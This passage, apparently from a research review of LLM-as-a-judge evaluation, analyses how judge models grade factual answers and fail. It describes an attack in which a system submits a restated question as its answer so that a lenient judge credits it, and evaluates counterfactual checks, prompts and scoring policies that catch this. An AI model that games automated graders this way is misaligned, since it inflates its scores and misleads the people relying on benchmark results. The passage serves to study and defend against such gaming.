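| Colloquial wording | GPT-4.1 | Gemma-7B | 17.1% | 2.4% |
| Colloquial wording | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | 40.5% | 4.8% |
| Complex rewriting | GPT-4.1 | BERT | 57.1% | 51.7% |
| Complex rewriting | Mistral-7B | BERT | 90.0% | 15.1% |
| Omitted details | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | 78.4% | 0.3% |
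| Unsupported additions | GPT-4.1 | BERT | 11.2% | 11.2% |

When details were omitted, the check reduced 294 of 375 apparent successes to one. This is unsurprising, since removing a detail is likely to change the claim. The colloquial rewrites are more relevant to reworded questions because they are supposed to be paraphrases. The check also removed more than 85% of their successes against Gemma-7B, but only about a fifth of GPT-4.1's successes against BERT, so the inflation in successes depends on the verifier as well as the rewriter.

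The check can also reverse a comparison. With complex rewriting against BERT, Mistral-7B seems to be the stronger attacker by 33 points, but GPT-4.1 leads by almost 37 points when a rewrite must preserve the claim to count.

Cen and colleagues also tested two filters that need less compute. One keeps only rewrites whose sentence embedding, a numerical summary of meaning, is close enough to that of the original. For GPT-4.1's rewrites that omit details, this filter lowered the success rate against Gemma-7B from 41.1% to 40.3%, while AtomEval lowered it to 2.1%. Removing a date barely changes a sentence's embedding because the sentence is still about the same thing. The other filter removes improbable text, so it catches few fluent rewrites that change the meaning.

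AtomEval makes mistakes of its own. Cen and colleagues had two experts label 400 rewrites, and their published rates imply the counts below.

| Check | Faithful rewrites accepted (of 180) | Changed rewrites accepted (of 220) |
|---|---|---|
| Full AtomEval | 170 | 40 |
| Whole claim judged at once | 168 | 110 |

Judging the whole claim at once let through half of the rewrites that changed the meaning. Splitting the claim into parts reduced this to 18% without rejecting more of the faithful rewrites. Because some changed rewrites still got through, even the corrected success rates may be somewhat too high. The higher rate for whole claims also suggests that a judge asked only whether two questions mean the same thing will accept too many rewrites, at least when they are designed to cause trouble.

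The method would need some changes to work on questions, because a question makes no claim. One can turn a question into a statement with a gap, such as "the 2002 Winter Olympics were held in ___". The check then has to confirm that the reworded question keeps the same parts and has the gap in the same place. In the forest example, the reworded question keeps most of the parts but moves the gap from the organism to the forest.

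The check would also have to run in both directions. AtomEval lets a rewrite add information, because a false claim remains false when more is added to it. But adding a condition to a question can change its answer. "Which city has hosted the Winter Olympics?" has many right answers, and adding "in 2002" leaves only one. Faghih and colleagues guard against this by requiring each version of a question to entail the other.

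### Which question did the answer fit?

Matching the answer to the question is the last chance to notice a changed question that earlier checks missed. A judge could receive the answer with the original and changed questions, unlabelled and in random order, and decide for each question whether the text answers it. This works for the answer "Tropical rainforests" when one question asks what breaks down plant material, because a rainforest is the wrong kind of thing. It doesn't work when the edit changes a detail but not the type of answer. For example, "Turin" is a sensible answer to a question about which city hosted the Winter Olympics, whether the year is 2002 or 2006.

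When rewording a question changes its answer, the judge needs a reference answer to each version. If the system answers "Turin", the judge can grade that against "Salt Lake City" and then against "Turin", and the two verdicts show which question the system answered. This resembles counterfactual evaluation, except that both references are true, each for its own question. The operator has to know the answer to the reworded question, which is easy if the edit was deliberate. If the meaning changed by accident, nobody will have written a second reference.

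None of the three studies of reworded questions measured how well a judge identifies which question an answer fits. Rahman and Lybarger's judge grades on four criteria, but this is not one of them. Dubrovsky and colleagues compare letters. Cho and Watson come closest, with a component that ranks answers by how well they align with the original question, but they don't report how often it picks the right question. Cen and colleagues' human labels test only the meaning check.

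Another approach is to show a model only the answer and have it write the question that was probably asked, usually several times. A program or a judge then compares these reconstructions with the original question. An early example, InterrogateLLM (2024), was designed to detect made-up answers and treats an answer as suspect if the reconstructed questions are far from the original. When the input has been reworded, researchers can compare the reconstructions with both versions of the question to see which is closer.

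A model can reconstruct a question from its answer only if the answer contains enough information. It can recover the question almost word for word from "The 2006 Winter Olympics were held in Turin", but not from "Turin" alone, which answers thousands of questions. Reconstruction therefore suits long answers better than the short ones that many factual benchmarks require.

The comparison must also be stricter than a similarity score. The questions about 2002 and 2006 differ in one digit, and Cen and colleagues' results suggest that embeddings are poor at detecting differences that small. Comparing names, dates and numbers separately would help.

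An answer can be false even if a model can reconstruct the question from it perfectly. "The 2002 Winter Olympics were held in Denver" is false, but the original question is easy to reconstruct from it, so the answer still needs to be graded against the reference. A restated question submitted as an answer would be the easiest to reconstruct from, because the model would only have to copy it.

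## Tests of the judges themselves

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. *Judging the Judges* did this in 2024 with 400 questions from TriviaQA, nine answering systems and 13 judges. Eleven of the judges were language models. The other two were string-matching rules, one requiring an exact match and the other accepting any text that contains a reference answer.

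### Agreement with people

People hardly disagreed about these answers. On a sample of 1,200, each of three graders matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time on average. Most judges also had high percentages, but a percentage can flatter a judge. If a system gets 90 of 100 questions right, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

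Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader marks answers correct. For the judge that accepts every answer, both are 0.90 and κ is 0. *Judging the Judges* uses a similar measure, Scott's π. Human graders scored 0.96 when compared with their own majority verdict. The best judges (Llama-3 70B, Llama-3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo) scored 0.87 or 0.88. Llama-3 8B scored 0.59, although it agreed with people on more than 80% of answers.

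The study also reports that judges with over 90% agreement could give a system a score more than 10 points away from the human one. This can't happen on a single set of answers. For example, a judge that disagrees with people on 8% of answers can be off by at most 8 points. It can happen if the agreement is an average over several systems and the score error is for one of them. Even the judges with a π above 0.80 were off by up to 5 points.

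The judges were better at ranking the systems than at scoring them. Mistral 7B had a π of only 0.66, but its ranking of the nine systems had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking. A judge that makes similar errors on every system can still put them in the right order. Restated questions could still distort the ranking, because a system that submits them as answers would benefit from an error that the judge doesn't make on the other systems.

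Newer judges can agree with an expert about as well as a second expert does. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three experts graded 1,994 answers against references, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1. The average κ between two experts was 0.801. Of the 54 judges tested, Mixtral-8x22B had a κ of 0.813 with the experts, GPT-4.1 had 0.792 and Claude Sonnet 4 had 0.768. A newer model wasn't always a better judge. Gemma-3 27B came third by correlation with the experts' average score, while the chat version of GPT-5 came 33rd.

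Judges can agree almost completely with human graders on short factual questions. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge agreed with a human grader on 98.0% of answers to single-answer questions and on at least 99.3% of answers to each of the two other question types. These figures are based on one person's labels for 50 answers per model for each question type.

### Lenient and strict judges

Judges in the 2024 study tended to err toward accepting answers. In the study's model, a judge gives the right verdict with probability P_c and otherwise marks the answer correct with probability P₊. An unbiased judge would have a P₊ of 0.5. The estimates of P₊ were 0.99 for Llama-2 70B, 0.90 for Llama-3 70B and 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo, but only 0.19 for JudgeLM 7B, a model trained for judging. GPT-4 Turbo, with a P_c of 0.87, would accept about 9% of wrong answers (0.13 × 0.69) and reject about 4% of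 correct ones.

These estimates call for some caution. The same study reports that the judges whose verdicts were closest to people's tended to wrongly reject more answers than they wrongly accepted. Under the model, this happens only if the share of correct answers exceeds P₊. That is possible for GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama-3 70B would require more than 90% of the answers to be correct, which is hard to believe when the nine systems that produced them included Llama-2 7B.

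GPT-4 Turbo's rejection rate varied with the type of error. It rejected 98.3% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of the underspecified ones, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that gives "Edward" and "Mary" without their numbers. It rejected only 20% of a leftover group that made up about 1% of the sample, so this figure may rest on a handful of answers. The printed example from this group is an apology for not knowing the answer. Like a restated question, an apology contains no answer, and the judge could only reply "correct" or "incorrect".

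Other judges have been too strict. Badshah and Sajjad compared the majority verdict of three judges with that of three people on three systems' answers to 100 questions from each of three datasets. The judges gave a lower score than the people in eight of the nine comparisons and the same score in the ninth. The largest gap was on TruthfulQA, where the judges gave Llama-3.1 70B a score of 48% and the people gave it 55%.

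*Beyond Case Law* (2026) found a stronger tendency in questions about statutes, which GPT-4o answered.

| Judge's verdict | People said "correct" | People said "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers, which gives a κ of about 0.74. Nearly all its errors were rejections of answers that people accepted, so it scored GPT-4o at 62.1%, while people scored it at 72.0%. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the reference but underspecified, a kind of answer that GPT-4 Turbo tended to accept in the trivia study. A judge's leniency therefore seems to depend on the model, the task, the instructions and the human graders' standard.

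### Fixed text and repeated questions

*Judging the Judges* also tested four dummy systems. One always submitted a reference answer word for word, so it was always correct. Of the other three, one always answered "Yes", one always answered "Sure", and one repeated the question, so all their answers were wrong.

The judges generally rejected answers that just repeated the question. They wrongly accepted "Yes" and "Sure" more often, and some did not accept all the answers copied from the references. Llama-2 70B misjudged many of the dummy answers, although it agreed fairly well with people on real ones. The study suggests that an answer unrelated to the question may lead a judge to mistakenly grade one of the reference answers in the prompt instead, but it did not test this explanation.

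The result for repeated questions differs sharply from that of Liu and colleagues, whose judges accepted between 62% and 99.8% of restated questions. The choice of models can't be the main reason, because both experiments included Mistral 7B and Llama-3.1 8B, which accepted most of the restated questions in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Both experiments also used TriviaQA.

The submissions differed, and a word-for-word copy is easier to recognise than a question with one small change, but the change was so small that it's unlikely to explain a gap of this size. The instructions differed more. The prompts in *Judging the Judges* came from guidelines for human graders and required a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", whereas Liu and colleagues told judges to output 1 if the submission "aligns with the question". This is further evidence that their instruction caused much of the acceptance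 they measured. A proper test would give the same judges the copied and reworded questions under both prompts.

### Judges that don't believe the reference

Counterfactual evaluation also requires the judge to grade against a reference that may contradict what it learned in training. Lee and colleagues tested this with 13 judges: three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models. They used 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google), PopQA (facts about well-known and obscure subjects) and SciQ (school science), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time.

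One random swap changed the number of University of California campuses from 10 to 126, the answer to another question in the dataset. In one plausible swap, GPT-5 replaced "volcanoes" with "glaciers" as what Iceland consists of. Lee and colleagues kept only plausible swaps that all 13 judges classified as wrong. For each reference, the judges graded an answer that matched it, using the SimpleQA prompt at a temperature of 0.

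With random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with true references to 49.8% with false ones, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Plausible swaps lowered GPT-4o's accuracy less, from 99.1% to 77.1%. These figures average over two kinds of answer, and accuracy differs greatly between them. The table gives the share of correct verdicts on SciQ with random swaps.

| Reference | Candidate answer | Right verdict | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
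|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Correct | 96.3% | 99.8% |
| True | False | Incorrect | 97.6% | 95.2% |
| False | True | Incorrect | 85.5% | 91.8% |
| False | False, matching the reference | Correct | 14.0% | 98.8% |

(The first two figures for GPT-4o average 97.0%, not the 98.5% in the main results. The figures for false references do agree with the main results.)

GPT-4o's drop came almost entirely from the last row, where it rejected 86% of answers that matched the reference in content, because both were false. In one printed example, the question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and both the reference and the answer are Bing Russell. The judge marked the answer incorrect on the grounds that the reference was wrong and the right answer was Shere Khan.

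Lee and colleagues trace these errors to what the judge learned in training, called its parametric knowledge. When they replaced a reference with the judge's own wrong answer, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. The drop was larger when the false reference was a famous person than an obscure one. It was smaller on FreshQA's fast-changing facts, which a judge is less likely to have learned firmly.

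### What this means for counterfactual evaluation

For counterfactual evaluation, the row that matters is the third, in which a correct answer meets a false reference. Its error rate is an estimate of the false-alarm rate. (It may be slightly too high, since the SimpleQA prompt also allows "not attempted", a verdict that would not raise an alarm.)

The next table gives this rate for all 13 judges, calculated from the published accuracies. The first figure in each cell is for random swaps and the second for plausible ones.

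| Judge | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3% / 3.4% | 14.5% / 6.3% | 1.5% / 0.5% | 6.0% / 0.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.2% / 6.1% | 18.8% / 11.7% | 1.8% / 1.2% | 6.4% / 5.1% |
| GPT-5 | 7.4% / 3.0% | 8.2% / 3.6% | 0.7% / 0.7% | 8.2% / 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8% / 44.4% | 52.0% / 70.9% | 18.8% / 30.6% | 23.9% / 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.5% / 5.2% | 12.5% / 18.2% | 0.9% / 1.8% | 4.2% / 1.1% |
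| Llama-3.3-70B | 25.9% / 12.8% | 57.9% / 36.5% | 8.0% / 4.8% | 16.6% / 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.4% / 6.1% | 3.8% / 33.6% | 0.2% / 1.7% | 1.5% / 6.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 25.4% / 15.8% | 31.9% / 33.6% | 4.9% / 4.7% | 14.4% / 1.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 35.4% / 26.6% | 76.9% / 59.2% | 8.2% / 7.7% | 24.4% / 12.8% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 5.1% / 11.0% | 8.8% / 29.5% | 0.6% / 2.2% | 2.4% / 2.4% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 11.3% / 16.3% | 16.1% / 36.6% | 2.5% / 4.2% | 11.3% / 4.0% |
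| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 29.3% / 9.0% | 76.0% / 22.3% | 7.0% / 1.9% | 22.8% / 1.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 16.4% / 6.2% | 25.4% / 5.8% | 1.9% / 0.9% | 11.1% / 2.0% |

GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4o nearly disappears here. Averaged over the four datasets, random swaps would cause false alarms on 6.1% of correct answers with GPT-5 and 7.6% with GPT-4o. The judge with the higher overall accuracy under false references can even be the worse choice. On SciQ with random swaps, the reasoning version of Qwen-3-4B was right 58.3% of the time and GPT-4o 49.8%, but the Qwen model would raise about five times as many false alarms.

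Larger models didn't consistently raise fewer false alarms. On SciQ with random swaps, the false-alarm rate rose from 3.8% for Qwen-2.5-7B to 76.9% for Qwen-2.5-72B, but fell from 52.0% for Llama-3.1-8B to 12.5% for Llama-3.1-70B. With random swaps, the reasoning version of Qwen-3-4B raised more false alarms than the ordinary version on all four datasets. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B raised more than its ordinary version on NQ-Open and SciQ, and slightly fewer on the other two. With plausible swaps, both reasoning versions raised fewer false alarms than the ordinary ones on all four datasets.

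The best kind of false answer also depends on the judge. On SciQ, random answers caused more false alarms for seven judges, including all three GPT models, and plausible answers caused more for the other six. Some of the six seem to have trouble telling similar answers apart. Llama-3.1-8B also accepted more than half of the plausible wrong answers when given the true reference, so distrust of the reference can't be its only problem.

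A low false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee that attacks will be caught, however. A judge that marks every answer incorrect whenever the reference seems false will never raise a false alarm, but it will also reject a restated question in the second grading, and the rule will then credit the restatement as a correct answer. Qwen-2.5-7B came close to doing this on SciQ with random swaps. It rejected 96.2% of the true answers, as it should have, but also 81.8% of the answers that matched the false reference. Failing to follow a reference that seems false can therefore cause missed attacks as well as false alarms.

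Lee and colleagues didn't submit restated questions, so their data can't show how often this would happen. Mistral-7B seemed to behave similarly in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, where it often rejected restated questions in the second grading after accepting them in the first. GPT-4o rarely did so in that experiment, but the SimpleQA prompt made it reject most matching answers in the swapped-reference study.

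### Why GPT-4o raised only 19 false alarms

Liu and colleagues counted 19 false alarms among 600 correct answers for GPT-4o, or 3.2%. In another experiment, the same dated version of the model had an accuracy of 49.8% under false references. The two results seem to conflict mostly because they cover different pairings of answers and references. The 49.8% includes false answers matched with false references, which counterfactual evaluation doesn't normally contain.

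With the right pairing and the four datasets weighted equally, the swapped-reference data predict about 45 false alarms in 600 (7.6%) for random swaps and about 16 (2.7%) for plausible ones. The observed 19 is close to the prediction for plausible swaps. It is well below the prediction for random swaps, and chance is unlikely to explain that difference, since 19 in 600 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 5%.

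The false references in the earlier experiment were unrelated to the true answers, so random swaps should be the closer comparison. An absurd reference like "Penguin" should have made GPT-4o rely more on its own knowledge and raise more than 45 false alarms. Something else must have lowered the number, unless an absurd reference is easier to tell apart from a correct answer.

The prompt is a likely cause. The SimpleQA prompt labels the reference the "gold target" but has no instruction for cases where the judge disagrees with it. The counterfactual prompt describes the false reference as unquestionably right. Lee and colleagues tried a similar instruction, in which they told GPT-4o to grade only by the reference and ignore outside knowledge. This reduced the drop in accuracy in all eight combinations of dataset and swap, for example from 48.7 to 34.1 points on SciQ with random swaps. They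 report the effect only for both kinds of answer together, so it's unclear how much of it came from fewer false alarms.

The choice of questions could also account for the difference. GPT-4o's rate with random swaps runs from 1.5% on PopQA to 14.5% on SciQ, so a different mixture of datasets can halve or double the average. Lee and colleagues think SciQ is hard because it asks about stable scientific facts that models know well. None of the six datasets in the earlier experiment is a science test, and one, GSM8K, consists of math word problems whose answers a judge would have to calculate rather than remember. The two experiments also differ in temperature, the number of verdicts and how the correct answers were written, but there is less reason to expect these differences to matter.

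The results for Llama-3.1-8B help check this comparison. It flagged 62.5% of correct answers in Liu and colleagues' experiment, and its rate in the swapped-reference data was between 19% and 71%. Either result would be enough to rule it out as a judge for counterfactual evaluation.

If parametric knowledge causes the false alarms, they should be concentrated on the facts in a benchmark that the judge has learned best, so a system would lose credit mostly for correct answers to familiar questions. Using several false references would help little with these questions, since the judge would reject each reference for the same reason.

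An operator can measure the rate before relying on the method by turning 200 of the benchmark's true answers into sentences and grading them against false references, with the prompt and judge that the benchmark will use. The operator can grade 200 restated questions in the same way to check for missed attacks.

### What the other prompt remedies did

The instruction to use only the reference was the most dependable remedy that Lee and colleagues tried with GPT-4o. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when false references replaced true ones on two of the datasets. A smaller drop is better.

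| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Worked examples with false references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Reason before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reason several times, take the majority | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

Asking the judge to reason first reduced the drop for plausible references on all four datasets. With random references, it increased the drop on three datasets and reduced it only on PopQA. Lee and colleagues read 50 random-swap cases that GPT-4o judged correctly under the standard prompt but incorrectly when it reasoned first. In all 50, GPT-4o used outside knowledge against the reference in its written reasoning. Taking a majority vote over several such verdicts didn't remove the error, because the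 same knowledge informs each verdict.

Two older grading prompts didn't solve the problem either. With the prompt from the 2023 study by Kamalloo and colleagues, the drop on SciQ with random references was 74.3 points. Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on cases in which the reference contradicts what the judges learned in earlier training, but haven't tested this.

Small changes in the format of a prompt or answer can also flip a judge's verdict. *Adversarial Cues in Decision Models Used as Judges* (Liu, 2026) found such errors in one hosted judging service but none in GPT-6 Sol on the same test.

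### What the judge sees

A judge's own knowledge can also mislead it when there is no reference for that knowledge to contradict. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a company preprint from October, varied the information given to a judge that was checking for errors. The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash. One of their datasets, HaluEval QA, pairs each question with a correct answer, a made-up one and a passage of supporting facts.

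The judge flagged 54% of correct answers as wrong when it was given the question and the answer, 20% when it was given the answer alone, and 15% when it was given the supporting passage. Removing the question helped, which is odd because the question contains no false information. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question leads the judge to form its own answer, which then serves as an unreliable reference. They caution that the two prompts without the passage also differed in wording, so the question may not explain the whole change.

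In a follow-up on 500 pairs, the judge did better with the reference answer in place of the passage. It flagged only 4.4% of correct answers, and its balanced accuracy, which averages its success on correct and made-up answers, was 0.919, compared with 0.852 with the passage and 0.645 with neither. Part of the gain is almost automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference. But the judge also flagged slightly more of the made-up answers, which don't repeat the reference (88.2%, against 85.0% with the passage).

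A reference can make a judge worse when many outputs are acceptable. On news summaries, the judge flagged 31% of correct sentences when it had the source article. Adding a good human-written summary raised this to 70%, apparently because the judge flagged accurate sentences that the human summary left out. The same could happen with open questions that have several right answers, and the standard evaluation would then reject honest answers.

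These results suggest that restated questions would be less effective if the standard evaluation showed the judge only the reference and the submission. With no question to align with, "In which city were the 2002 Winter Olympics held?" would have to pass as a match for "Salt Lake City". This would suit names better than dates, because the judge needs the question to decide whether "2002" and "February 2002" are equivalent. Kumar and colleagues didn't test it on restated questions. The second grading would still need the question, because a restatement compared only with "Penguin" should fail, and the rule would then credit it.

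A more expensive judge made little difference when the evidence was missing. Kumar and colleagues had three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, check 1,100 claims with and without the source documents. Without the documents, their balanced accuracies were between 0.565 and 0.587, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. With the documents, they were between 0.775 and 0.795. Only 32 of the 81 tested predictions from the preprint's theory met the standard that Kumar and colleagues had set in advance.

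One of their controls resembles giving the judge a false reference. The judge graded answers that another system had based on retrieved passages, but they gave it passages belonging to a different question. It raised 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, up from 12.4 with no passages. The wrong passages led it to reject more correct text, whereas some judges in the swapped-reference study ignored the wrong reference and accepted the true answer. The answers in this control depended on details from particular passages, which a judge is unlikely to have memorised. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that judges follow a false reference more readily when they have no firm knowledge of their own.

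## What detection does to benchmark scores

A benchmark score averages many verdicts, so every kind of judging error raises or lowers it. GPT-4o's counts from the experiment with restated questions are enough to estimate by how much.

### Two systems with the same knowledge

Imagine two systems that each know the answers to 40% of a benchmark's questions. On the other 60%, one guesses and gets them wrong, while the other restates the question. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o accepted 587 of 600 correct answers and 575 of 600 restated questions under the standard evaluation. The system that restates questions can therefore expect a score of

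0.4 × 587/600 + 0.6 × 575/600 = 96.6%.

After the counterfactual evaluation, 568 of the correct answers and 2 of the restated questions keep their credit, so the expected score drops to 38.1%. The same calculation works for the honest system and the other judges.

| Judge | Honest system, standard evaluation | Restating system, standard evaluation | Honest system, both gradings | Restating system, both gradings |
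|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 39.9% | 99.3% | 39.9% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4o | 39.8% | 96.6% | 38.3% | 38.1% |
| Gemma-12B | 40.3% | 87.1% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 37.8% | 73.2% | 36.4% | 47.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.9% | 82.2% | 34.3% | 56.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 85.9% | 88.0% | 23.9% | 11.4% |

With GPT-4o and the standard evaluation alone, a system that restates the question scores 95.8% with no knowledge and 97.8% with complete knowledge, so its score hardly depends on its knowledge. When the check for reworded questions is added, the scores range from 0.3% to 94.7%, so the benchmark measures knowledge again.

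This protection lowers the honest system's score by 1.6 points when it knows 40% of the answers, and would lower the score of a system that knew every answer by 3.2. With o1, it lowers neither score, at least in these counts. With GPT-3.5-turbo and Mistral-7B, restating the question still scores about 11 and 22 points more, respectively, than honest guessing after the second grading.

Real answers are often harder to grade than the experiment's, so the honest columns are probably too favourable to the judges.

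### When few submissions are attacks

A third of the submissions in the experiment were attacks. If cheating is rare in a real benchmark, the same judge's flags are much less reliable.

GPT-4o flagged 571 of 600 restated questions, 19 of 600 correct answers and 2 of 600 wrong ones. If 1% of 10,000 submissions are restated questions and half of the honest answers are correct, it should flag about 95 of the 100 restated questions and about 173 of the 9,900 honest answers (1.75%). Only about 35% of the 268 flagged submissions would be restated questions.

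In general, if a share π of submissions are attacks, d is the share of attacks that the judge flags and f is the share of honest answers that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

| Attacks among 10,000 submissions | Attacks flagged | Honest answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,333 (as in the experiment) | 3,172 | 117 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 952 | 158 | 86% |
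| 100 | 95 | 173 | 35% |
| 10 | 10 | 175 | 5% |

The judge is equally good in every row. The number of false alarms barely changes, but there are fewer attacks to find.

The calculation is less certain for o1 because it flagged none of 1,200 honest answers. By the usual rule of thumb (3 divided by the number of trials), its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.25%. That would give about 25 false alarms among the 9,900 honest submissions, against nearly 100 attacks caught, so at least about 80% of o1's flags would be right. This estimate assumes that the honest submissions are a fairly even mix of correct and wrong answers. If they were all correct, only the 600 correct answers in the experiment would be relevant, and the minimum would fall to about 67%.

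Whether the second grading is worthwhile also depends on how common attacks are. With 100 attacks among 10,000 submissions, GPT-4o's second grading removes about 96 unearned credits and 157 earned ones. The two numbers are equal when about 1.6% of submissions are attacks. Below that rate, the second grading introduces more grading errors than it corrects, although the unearned credits it removes would all have gone to cheats, while the loss of earned credits is spread over everyone.

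Flags are much more informative when the operator counts them by system. Suppose the 10,000 submissions come from 100 systems that each answer 100 questions, and one system restates every question. It gets about 95 flags, while an honest system gets one or two. If false alarms were independent and equally likely for every honest system, fewer than one in 50,000 honest systems would get ten or more. A system that restates only three questions might not stand out from the honest ones, but it would gain at most three points even if its flagged answers kept full credit.

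### How errors can reorder systems

If false alarms remove the same share of every system's correct answers, all the scores fall by the same proportion and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if one system's writing style triggers more false alarms than the others'.

One plausible cause is the full-sentence answer. It repeats most of the question's words, so a judge can mistake it for a paraphrase more easily than "Salt Lake City" alone.

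In the three datasets where Liu and colleagues used full-sentence answers, GPT-4o raised 14 false alarms in 300, compared with 5 in 300 in the three with reworded references. GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern, with 6 and 9. All 14 of GPT-4o's false alarms on full sentences came from HotpotQA and SQuAD, and none came from TriviaQA, the third full-sentence dataset. The answer's form and the dataset changed together, so either could explain the difference.

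If the gap were real, it could reverse the ranking of two systems with similar scores. For example, system A might answer 70 of 100 questions correctly in full sentences, and system B 69 in other forms. With GPT-4o's error rates of 14 in 300 for full sentences and 5 in 300 for other forms, and ignoring all other errors, A would score 66.7 and B 67.9.

A direct test would be easy to run. HotpotQA, SQuAD and TriviaQA have short reference answers, so an experimenter could submit each of the 300 correct answers twice, once as the bare phrase and once as the existing sentence, and compare the number of false alarms. A limited search found no such measurement.

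### Scoring a flagged answer

An operator can count a flagged answer as wrong, leave it out of the average or ask a person to review it. The next table applies each policy to the two systems that can correctly answer 40% of the questions, using GPT-4o's counts and assuming the person never makes a mistake.

| Policy | Honest system | Restating system | Answers a person reads, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
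| Count as wrong | 38.3% | 38.1% | None |
| Leave out of the average | 38.8% | 91.4% | None |
| Send to a person | 39.5% | 39.3% | 1.5 (honest), 58 (restating) |

Leaving flagged answers out of the score is a bad mistake. It removes almost all of the questions that the restating system didn't know, so the system's score is mostly an average over the questions it did know. The system therefore keeps nearly everything it gained by cheating, even though the policy seems neutral because nobody gets a mark for a doubtful answer.

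An operator could instead drop a flagged question for every system. All systems would again be scored on the same questions, but a cheating system could remove hard questions from everyone's test by restating them. False alarms would also remove too many questions. If 100 honest systems each had an independent 1.75% chance of a false alarm on each question, about 83% of the questions would be falsely flagged at least once.

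Counting flagged answers as wrong is simple and removes the incentive to cheat, at a small cost to honest systems. Sending them to a person recovers most of that cost. In the example with 10,000 submissions and 1% attacks, the person would read 268 answers and restore credit to about 157. The work is quick because the reader only has to see whether the text states the reference answer. (A person who knows that all the answers were flagged may become too suspicious, so it would help to mix in some unflagged ones.)

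A panel of other models could replace the person, but the voting rule needs care because many judges lean toward acceptance. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the AICET centre at the National University of Singapore, describes 14 models that checked whether feedback was valid. They recognised valid feedback over 96% of the time but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote reduced the largest error only from 17.6% to 14.8%, while treating feedback as invalid when at least 4 of the 14 models objected reduced it to 2.8%. Judging flagged answers is a different task, but a simple majority of lenient judges could well restore credit to the attacks that the second grading had caught.

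Accusing an entrant should also require stronger evidence than withholding credit. When the attack rate is 1%, an operator who disqualified entrants over single flags would be wrong roughly two-thirds of the time.

### Correcting a score for known errors

Even without attacks, a judge's errors move the score away from the true accuracy. If the operator knows the judge's error rates, a formula can correct for this on average. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

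Let θ be the true share of correct answers, q₁ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The share p that the judge accepts is, on average,

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Solving for θ gives the corrected score:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues use a judge with q₀ = 0.7 and q₁ = 0.9 as their running example. If it accepts 50% of a system's answers, the corrected score is (0.5 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 33%. Without the correction, this judge's scores are too high for systems whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for those above it.

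The operator has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from a calibration set, which contains answers that both people and the judge have graded. These estimates are uncertain too. With n answers in the test, m₀ wrong answers and m₁ correct ones in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

For n = 1,000 and a calibration set of 100 wrong and 100 correct answers, the 95% interval around 33% is about ±12 points. The raw score of 50% has an interval of only ±3 points, but it is centered on the wrong value. Most of the added width comes from the 100 wrong answers, because this judge makes more errors on those. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive a better split, here about 127 wrong and 73 correct, which would narrow the interval to about ±11 points.

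Human labels can also estimate accuracy without a judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, and none produced a corrected score with lower variance than human labels alone. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough to be worth using as a judge. The correction is most useful where the judge is good and the benchmark is far too big for people to grade.

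#### What restated questions do to the correction

GPT-4o's rates on honest answers in the standard evaluation were q₁ = 0.978 and q₀ = 0.988. With these rates, the formula corrects the honest system's raw score from 39.8% back to 40%, but it raises the restating system's score from 96.6% to 98.8%, making it less accurate.

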